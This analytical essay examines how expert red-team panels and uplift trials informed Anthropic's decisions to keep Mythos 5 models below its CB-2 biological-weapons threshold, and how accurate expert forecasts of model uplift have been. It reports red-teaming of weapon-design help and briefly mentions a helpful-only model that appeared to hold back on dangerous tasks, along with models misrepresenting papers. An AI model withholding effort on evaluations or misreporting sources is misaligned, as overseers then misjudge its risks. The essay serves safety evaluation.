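The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise that Anthropic ran with the firm Frontier Design. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three teams had a plant disease expert, two of whom were world leaders in relevant subjects, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three plant disease teams on scientific quality and feasibility.

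If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places about one time in five (3/6 × 2/5), so the exercise can't show that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. It does suggest that the specialists no longer had a large advantage, which is worrying because CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists. But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would normally have been on this task.

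The graders also estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Their answers ranged from 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so their estimates imply a speedup of between 20 and almost 50 times. These estimates are expert impressions too, and the highest was more than twice the lowest.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence was another test by Dyno, on a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Models had to predict which altered versions of the virus's shell would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the highest median score under all five sets of conditions. When the test included potentially misleading training data, the other models got worse but Mythos 5 held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

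On the RNA test, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview at design and better at prediction. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's. It improved further on most measures when it had more time and could read eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and their scores. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top people in the field on a task of this length. Anthropic regards both of Dyno's tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing something dangerous.

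As a third piece of evidence, the red teamers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several independently reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Deloitte's panel found it more realistic and more self-critical than Mythos Preview. The chemists rated it at or near specialist level, and occasionally close to the level of a world-leading expert.

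Anthropic wrote in September that no expert had yet given any model the top grade, the level of a world-leading expert. Under the rule Anthropic published in April, there was therefore no sign of CB-2 in the June panel's grades, yet Anthropic thought the model was close to the threshold. It did not cite the rule in its June reasoning. It seems to have found the comments and the crop exercise more informative than the grades. That is sensible, but it means the only published number for expert testimony did not reflect the company's concern.

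### The two weaknesses

Anthropic weighed this evidence against two limitations that it considered "most disqualifying". The first was weak original thinking. Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published work, but reviewers rarely considered its ideas novel. When it went beyond the literature, they needed their own expertise to tell promising suggestions from speculation. The second was poor strategic judgment. The model extended whatever plan a user gave it, offered optimistic timelines that it had to retract, and failed to account for how errors accumulate over a long project. Deloitte's testers noticed that it often identified a flaw in a request and then carried out the request anyway.

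A new planning trial gave Anthropic some support for this. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, tried to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five chose the same class of biological agent, and experts who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. In a parallel trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, but problems with untested physics and scaling up still limited their plans.

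The two weaknesses are relevant, since a world-leading specialist is valuable to a weapons program largely because they have unpublished ideas and know which ones to abandon. A model that can do neither is a poor replacement, even if it reads quickly. The argument is weaker for a team that already has some talent, since its members could supply the judgment themselves and use the model for everything else. Anthropic accepted much of this, writing that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such teams and "materially increase their chances of success" in developing a novel biological weapon.

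The crop exercise is also partly at odds with the weaknesses, because the organizers required the teams to come up with novel approaches and generalists did well. Perhaps the people had the ideas and the model filled in the details. If so, the exercise shows less about the model than the ranking suggests. Anthropic reported that reviewers of this exercise, too, rarely saw anything genuinely new from the model. The test with misleading data is easier to reconcile with poor strategic judgment, because ignoring a bad dataset is a different skill from telling a user that a project will fail.

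Anthropic also said it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. It listed this as a limitation that compounded the other two, but it is a limitation of the testing rather than of the model. Untested designs might fail, or they might work better than the reviewers expected. Under the 2025 policy, a gap like this would have been a reason to treat the model as over the threshold.

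The reviewers' criticisms were the main reason Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2. If they had reported original ideas and sound judgment from the model, the only remaining grounds for that decision would have been the gaps in the planning trials and Anthropic's general doubts about testing, since results were strong almost everywhere else. Expert testimony decided the outcome more clearly here than in any of the 2025 decisions about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

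### Reasons for discounting good results

Anthropic gave less weight to short trials and high scores because, it said, AI in many fields does worse in real work than on well-defined tests. The company knew this best from software engineering and believed it also applied to biology.

This is a reasonable prior, supported by plenty of experience. But it applies equally to every future model, and Anthropic did not say how large the discount should be or what result would be good enough to overcome it. Anthropic also discounted only what the model did well in a short session, and counted what it did badly in full. This is defensible because a weakness that appears when experts are trying to get the most out of a model will probably appear in ordinary use too. Still, a few hours or days may be too short to learn how to get around it.

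The second reason was that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts. When users steered Mythos 5 badly, its performance dropped quickly. This is a more convincing argument about novices than about the well-resourced teams that CB-2 concerns. Such a team could hire someone skilled with language models, as the organizers of the crop exercise did for every biologist. Anthropic itself expected better tools and prompting to reduce two of the reported problems, invented citations and forgetting constraints during long sessions.

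Some of the weaknesses may also have been specific to the version tested. The specialists used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which occasionally considered refusing dangerous tasks or seemed to hold back on them. Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but it had not directly compared that version with the final model.

### New filters without the CB-2 designation

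Although Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, it gave Fable 5 new protections aimed at the same danger. Classifiers detected advanced biology research and, in Anthropic's apps, passed the conversation to an older, less capable Claude Opus model. Vetted scientists were to get access to the full model through a separate program. Anthropic explained that it was still concerned and that the model might already replace world-class experts "in a few areas".

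Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut the blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

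Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, a later model, less extensive biology protections than Mythos 5 because it considered Opus 5 weaker. Both models had the same designations (CB-1 but not CB-2), so the threshold did not determine which models got the filters. The automated biology tests don't show an obvious gap between the two. Anthropic later called Opus 5 its previous best model on the RNA test, and on the older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56. The company must have based the distinction on something else, probably its view of the models' overall ability and what the red teamers had reported about Mythos 5.

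A CB-2 designation would most likely have affected security, if it had changed anything. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls on the model's weights. It admitted that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. Filters do not prevent theft, and states are the actors best able to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic said that it did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts, and that the risk was no higher than for other models on the market. It was still working on better protection. As with the ASL-4 decision in 2025, finding that the model had crossed the higher threshold would have been much more awkward for Anthropic than finding that it had not.

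There is a good argument for separating protections from thresholds. Danger increases gradually, and a company that waits for a model to cross a threshold before adding filters will add them late. Anthropic's approach put a filter on Fable 5 while the experts were still debating. The disadvantage is that a company can relax a voluntary protection more easily than one its policy requires. The August change may have been justified, but no published threshold determined how much biology Fable 5 should block, either before or after the change.

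The designation "below CB-2" still sounds reassuring to outsiders, who could easily miss that the same company expected the model to significantly help a capable weapons team.

### The revised wording of CB-2

Between April and June, Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2.

| | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
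| What the model does | Significantly helps them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces scarce experts, so that the team can do everything from design to deployment without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| Potential harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

Anthropic had said in April that a change was likely. It acknowledged that, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help, because they made almost any scientist more productive. It said it had meant something closer to having a world-leading expert constantly available. An older version of its policy had described the danger similarly, as a model that lets newly qualified PhD biologists approach the ability of a state weapons team.

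Mythos 5 probably met the old threshold's definition as written. In February, Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 on the grounds that it could not "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors". In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, Anthropic could have placed Mythos 5 below the threshold only by arguing about the scale of the harm, which it did not do.

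The revision probably did not change Anthropic's decision. Two months earlier, the company had explained how it interpreted the old wording and had used that interpretation to clear Mythos Preview. If the old wording had still applied in June, Anthropic would presumably have read it the same way and reached the same result. The revision mattered more to outsiders, who could have used the old wording, but not the new, to argue that Mythos 5 met the threshold.

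People can still disagree about how much of an expert's work the model has to replace. The new definition covers the whole process from design to deployment, so Anthropic could say that the model might replace experts in a few areas yet remain below the threshold. But if a team lacks only one rare specialist, and that specialist works in one of those areas, the model would remove the team's remaining barrier. Whether this counts depends on which areas Anthropic meant, and it did not name them.

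The new wording also makes expert testimony more important. A company can measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. It is harder to measure whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, because there are few such people to compare it with, and the best judges of whether it thinks like one are other specialists. The crop exercise was an attempt at a direct comparison, but it also relied on experts to grade the results.

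### The August Risk Report and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic had promised to review its protections against novel weapons in its next Risk Report. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, nine weeks after releasing Fable 5, with a section on the revised CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the document but had not.

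Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February and April. In June it raised the rating to low but still not negligible, although it described its analysis as very similar to February's. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low throughout, but added in June that the risk was higher than for any previous model.

The August report also disclosed a gap in the protections for known weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic. Still, the gap began when ASL-3 was first activated for Claude Opus 4 and lasted almost a year, and expert testing of the models' abilities would not have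 revealed it.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1. The biology experts' median uplift grade was again 2, and those who had tested both models rated the new one no higher than Mythos 5. Automated tests showed modest gains. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2 and applied the expanded filters.

It repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

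The second exercise suggests that the June ranking was partly luck, but it does not cast the same doubt on the broader finding. Together, the two exercises suggest that specialists using these models have at most a small advantage over generalists. Anthropic and its partner thought that generalists had largely closed the gap and that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details. For example, specialists saw that combining certain resistance genes had a drawback that the model did not mention.

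Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the two weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the higher threshold, and it reported two more weaknesses. The model now almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, which is harder for a non-expert to catch. It also planned experiments badly, presenting guesses as precise figures and ignoring limits on space and staff that users had specified.

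For the first time, Anthropic also asked its STEM Fellows, who have scientific training, to try to design a dangerous agent with the model. They found that it challenged weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones, nearly the opposite of what the expert reviewers reported. The fellows' plans were still only marginally feasible, and they had to draw on their own knowledge to ask useful questions. Both accounts may be accurate if the model challenges some users and goes along with others, but Anthropic did not explain the difference.

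The specialists had tested a helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were "somewhat more pronounced" in it than in the released model. Anthropic had also seen similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1, and said that the issue only modestly reduced its confidence. But the weaknesses were the reason for the decision, so exaggerating them would bias it toward "not crossed". Anthropic had used helpful-only versions in earlier assessments to avoid underestimating a model, but here the practice may have led it to do so.

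### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. As before, it put strong biology filters on the public version and made the other version available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity as the reason for restricting it.

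Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the results of a larger exercise with two new tasks, on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths task. A team with an expert on bacterial viruses submitted the highest-rated report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described the model's failures of judgment as "subtle yet pervasive".

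Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, and that the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. In June, the estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days. Mythos 5.2 was presumably not five times less useful than Mythos 5, so these estimates must depend heavily on the task and the graders. They can help compare two models on the same exercise, but they would make a poor threshold.

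Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 and thought that most such decisions turned out well, but objected to the method. Anthropic gathers a lot of data, Mowshowitz wrote, "and then we vibe": each model is somewhat better than the last, the numbers rise, and the company decides whether this one has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcame the usual weaknesses.

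Anthropic's published reasoning answers this only in part. In April it specified how many experts would have to give a top grade. It had explained in September that automated tests are necessary but not sufficient for this decision, because they capture neither general gains in research productivity nor the messiness of real laboratories. That is a fair defense of using judgment, but it does not explain how the judgment could ever be that a model has crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses grew from two to four between June and September while the models improved, and experts who look for faults in a model will probably always find some.

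A company can say what expert findings would change its decision without reducing that decision to a score. Anthropic could state which of the four weaknesses would have to disappear before it concluded that a model had reached CB-2, and how many reviewers would have to agree that they were gone. It could also state what feasibility score, well above 3 out of 10, it would consider alarming.

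## How well expert impressions predict what people can do with a model

When specialists report that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that its weaknesses would hinder them, they are predicting what other people will manage to do. They have seen the model's answers, but usually not anyone acting on them. Forecasting studies and controlled trials from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how accurate such predictions are. Experts expected models' progress on a virology test to take years longer than it did. They also greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

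### When experts expected models to match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people, and then how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that chance.

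The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a news report on Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team, more than five years earlier than most participants expected.

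This makes the specialists look complacent, but their forecast of what would follow from such a score is also doubtful. Later in 2025, after o3 had reached that level, the institute asked another group how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the second had a different mix of people and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Companies had also added safeguards by then, which the first group had expected to cancel much of the added risk. Still, the later forecasts did not show the predicted fivefold rise. If a developer asks experts in advance what score would worry them, as OpenAI did for its Critical marks, the experts may feel differently once a model gets that score.

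### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on what beginners can do comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks. Three "core" tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

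The organizers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants got a stocked laboratory but no protocols or technical help. The scientists who judged their results did not know who had used a model.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and four in the model group (5.2%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks down the results by task:

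| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, though a very large one is unlikely. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

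A METR post (2026) by a co-author of the trial warns that such trials may underestimate how much models can help people in the real world. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped with troubleshooting. On the other hand, the organizers supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results offer limited reassurance about the far stronger models of late 2026.

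### What the experts had predicted

Before anyone had seen the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people in each group would complete the three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the median forecasts with the outcome. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

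| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The trial was too small to estimate the ratio precisely, but large enough to test some of the forecasts. If the forecast 27% success rate with models had been right, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished. Only four did, which is far too few to explain by chance. The overall forecast for the internet group implied about nine successes, and if it was right, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of a result as low as the actual five. As a group, the forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with models, but they may have been about right for people without them.

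The virologists were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated beginners. They thought 30% would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure. The ratio between their two medians is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated, although dividing medians only roughly indicates what individual virologists expected. They seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged the models, which is not very surprising, since knowing how to grow cells is different from knowing how well a beginner will do it.

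Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups are noisy. But they ranked everyone by accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15, which would happen less than 2% of the time if accuracy were unrelated to group.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which subject experts' forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than laypeople's, though both groups underestimated the epidemic. This would not conflict with superforecasters outperforming experts, because superforecasters aren't ordinary laypeople. Experts may forecast better than people with no preparation but worse than people with long practice at forecasting.

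The trial's designers had also consulted experts and run pilot tests, and they planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The full sequence was harder than they expected, but growing cells was easier, even though people usually learn that skill from a mentor.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial covered only one way that models might add to the risk.

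### Written work gives a different answer

Text-based trials have found much larger effects, including Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

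The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. The novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A specialist who judges a model by its best answers may therefore overestimate how much it will help a beginner, even with a task done entirely on paper.

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights compared experts' impressions with measured uplift more directly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks. Some worked without a model, some had one from the start, and others wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved a model.

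The study counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Specialists separately judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Type of weapon | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
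| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, but only one came with a material gain. A specialist can be right that a model teaches like an expert even if its users do no better than they would with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction had become "a baseline capability, not a differentiator".

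Their test for material uplift was strict, so the model may still have given a smaller benefit where the table says "no". Nobody carried out the plans, and both columns rely on specialists' opinions. But the uplift column is based on comparing plans from people with and without the model, and a red teamer probing a model alone cannot make that comparison.

### Where impressions go wrong

An expert in a red-teaming session also shapes what the model produces. They ask precise questions, drop bad suggestions and pursue good ones, and the resulting plan can look like the model's work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this guidance is one reason models do well with trained researchers but helped novices so little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better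 questions and can evaluate the answers.

This is a serious problem for the novice thresholds, CB-1 and High. It matters less for CB-2, because a well-resourced team could include someone who steers the model well, as the teams in Anthropic's plant-disease exercise did.

Experts may also correct an error without noticing how much it would hinder someone with less expertise. In the DNA task, models often gave the wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about equally often. A molecular biologist would probably have spotted many of the models' mistakes and moved on.

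Reviewers can also underestimate what people can do with a model. They tend to treat a written plan as a failure if it contains a critical mistake, but someone in a laboratory can notice that something went wrong and try again. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts than people without them. Counting the fatal errors in a plan doesn't show how many of them a persistent person would eventually fix.

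First impressions may be too favorable. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people using models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Red teamers often have only hours or days with a model, so they have much less time to revise a favorable first impression.

Specialists also tend to judge a model against the last one they used. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a study of influenza forecasting, warns that experts are prone to overconfidence and anchoring (staying too close to a starting point). A virologist who last tried a chatbot two years ago may start with too low an estimate of what current models can do. In *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study, virologists doubted that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans, though many expected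 their views to change as they learned more about AI. A red teamer who tests every release may notice small improvements but overlook the older baselines in the companies' policies.

Nobody can safely test the dangerous designs, which is a further problem for specialists whether or not they are alarmed. Harmless substitutes help, but someone still has to judge how similar they are to the dangerous ones.

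### What specialists notice that tests miss

Most of these errors come from predicting what a user will achieve with a model's output. Specialists are more reliable when they describe the output itself. For instance, SecureBio's virologists saw improvements in ChatGPT agent that did not show up in its mostly flat scores.

Experts can also recognize an answer that looks right but would fail. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misdescribed real papers, which a check for invented citations would not catch. In such cases, an expert may see less risk than the model's score suggests.

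Specialists can also identify where in a long process a model helps. The Active Site trial found no benefit from models on its main measure. But Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of participants with a model than without one completed each of 21 steps. Choosing those steps required knowing the work well, and someone still has to judge whether getting further without finishing is dangerous. An attacker who gets stuck later in the process might find a collaborator for the rest or just need more time, so the step-by-step result is somewhat less reassuring than the main result.

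Red teaming is also faster than running a trial. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use at each release. It also says comparable studies of expert teams working on novel weapons would be much harder, because the teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define. Developers may therefore have to rely on expert impressions for CB-2, where nobody has measured how accurate those impressions are.

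### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How a specialist interprets a strong answer from a model depends a lot on what they think laboratory work requires. If laboratory work is mostly skill that no text can convey, a novice with perfect written advice would still be far from able to make a weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Scientists from the original institute had to work beside the staff, who then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions. Some of the knowledge they needed belonged to individuals, and some existed only in teams that had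 worked together. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasizes hands-on mentorship and the muscle and sense memory that delicate procedures require.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper from December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and argue that a model can put guidance for them into words. Their leading example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no formal scientific training but built a bomb by relying on online sources and working through problems. They claim that his chemistry was harder than the manipulations involved in working with animal viruses.

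Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they wrote that safety tests overlook the help that models give to both skilled people and beginners. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, language models can substitute for knowledge that people used to acquire over decades.

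Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that nobody has yet written down. Some skills are unconscious, so even the expert can't describe them. A novice also can't tell when the model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice has to be adapted to local equipment and conditions.

The Breivik case is limited evidence because it shows that one determined amateur succeeded, but not how many others tried and gave up, and it concerns chemistry rather than biology. The Soviet case concerns a military factory, which had to produce far more than a small group might be content with. The judgment that models gave "accurate guidance" in conversations is again an expert's opinion of a text. People in the Active Site trial had newer models and a stocked laboratory, and 82% of them still failed to produce a harmless virus.

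The trial only partly favors the skeptics. Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 pilot with only eight people and basic protocols, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many thought. The larger trial partly supports this. Without a mentor or a model, 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells, a standard example of a skill taught in person. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, so video may convey some of what text can't.

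Success rates for assembling DNA were under 20%, at least partly because the models got sequences and materials wrong. This information can be written down, so a better model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's manual skills. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer such mistakes. A developer that sees novices fail therefore needs to know why before treating the result as evidence of a lasting barrier.

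### Getting more out of a small panel

Red-teaming panels are small, with one expert for the ASL-4 question in 2025 and seven in OpenAI's survey. A larger panel helps less than one might think if its members tend to make the same mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nobody has published a value of ρ for these panels. If it were 0.5, seven experts would be worth 1.75 independent ones and 14 would be worth less than 1.9. Adding more virologists would then achieve little, and it might be more useful to add people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as good forecasters or people who teach beginners.

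People who study structured expert elicitation, the practice of collecting expert opinions by fixed rules, recommend several precautions that suit small groups, such as having experts record their answers separately before they talk. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. The forecasters may have learned from the data or just drifted toward the group. Their first answers are valuable because they were given before either could happen.

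Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational specialists score each plan independently. They added another specialist when two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale. Anthropic's rubric for its Mythos models gives experts a common scale, and the company said that several experts reached the same view independently. It did not say whether they graded the model before discussing it with each other. Neither did OpenAI in describing its seven-expert survey.

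Another precaution is to publish disagreements among the experts. Anthropic has done this better than OpenAI, since it reported outlying grades from its Mythos panels, while OpenAI gave only averages from its ChatGPT agent survey. An average of 7.7 could mean that everyone was fairly impressed, or that most were very impressed and one saw a serious flaw.

The companies' published methods do not include calibration questions, which are questions whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. Experts' answers to them show who tends to be right and how confident each expert should be. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a well-known method that gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions. Parry and colleagues' 12 questions similarly identified the most accurate forecasters.

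Developers could test their experts' predictions with little extra work, because they already run trials alongside their red teaming. For example, before the biologists began work with Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have asked its red teamers how many critical failures the average protocol would contain. The average was 4.3, so a specialist who guessed 1 was probably overestimating what the model's users could do, and one who guessed 10 was probably underestimating it. After a few releases, the company would know whose alarm had been a good guide to the results and whether its panel usually guessed too high or too low.

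## What outside reviewers could check and what they concluded

Only the developers could test their experts' predictions in this way, because they hold the experts' individual answers. Outsiders mostly see an average grade, a few quoted phrases and the company's summary of what the specialists praised or criticized. Without the conversations, a reader can't tell whether "qualitatively different" or "poor strategic judgment" describes a pattern across many sessions or one memorable exchange.

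Developers sometimes leave out basic facts about their expert panels. OpenAI reported how many experts completed its ChatGPT agent survey and how long they had spent with the model, but not how many Signature Science specialists judged whether the model was Critical. Anthropic published the spread of grades for Mythos Preview, but did not say how many partners had found Opus 4 unlike anything they had tested.

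In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated that question sets and similar benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered these the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because companies published too little about the others. By that measure, Anthropic's assessments were the hardest of the three to check, even though the company published more about its experts than most developers did.

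*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards are robust. But Google DeepMind said almost nothing about its safeguards in its report, and xAI said it had filters against chemical and biological misuse without explaining what they were.

A transcript in which a virologist gets useful answers from an unprotected model could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some of this material secret. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact Risk Reports for legal reasons or to protect public safety, privacy or its intellectual property. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. But public safety doesn't explain why a company would withhold the number of experts, the hours they worked or whether they graded the model before comparing notes.

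Government testers can handle more sensitive material. In 2025 Anthropic relied on the British and American AI institutes for its chemical assessment, and OpenAI later reported the US center's conclusion about GPT-5.5. In both cases, government findings supported a decision that the company made and explained.

The process can be much less orderly when officials disagree with a company. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, US officials raised concerns about Claude Fable 5's safeguards through informal talks after its release. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions. SecureBio thought a similar scramble over biological capabilities would be more dangerous because they are harder to measure than hacking ability.

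### MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 a group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but it thought the decision depended far too much on slow, subjective evaluations by a small number of people. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

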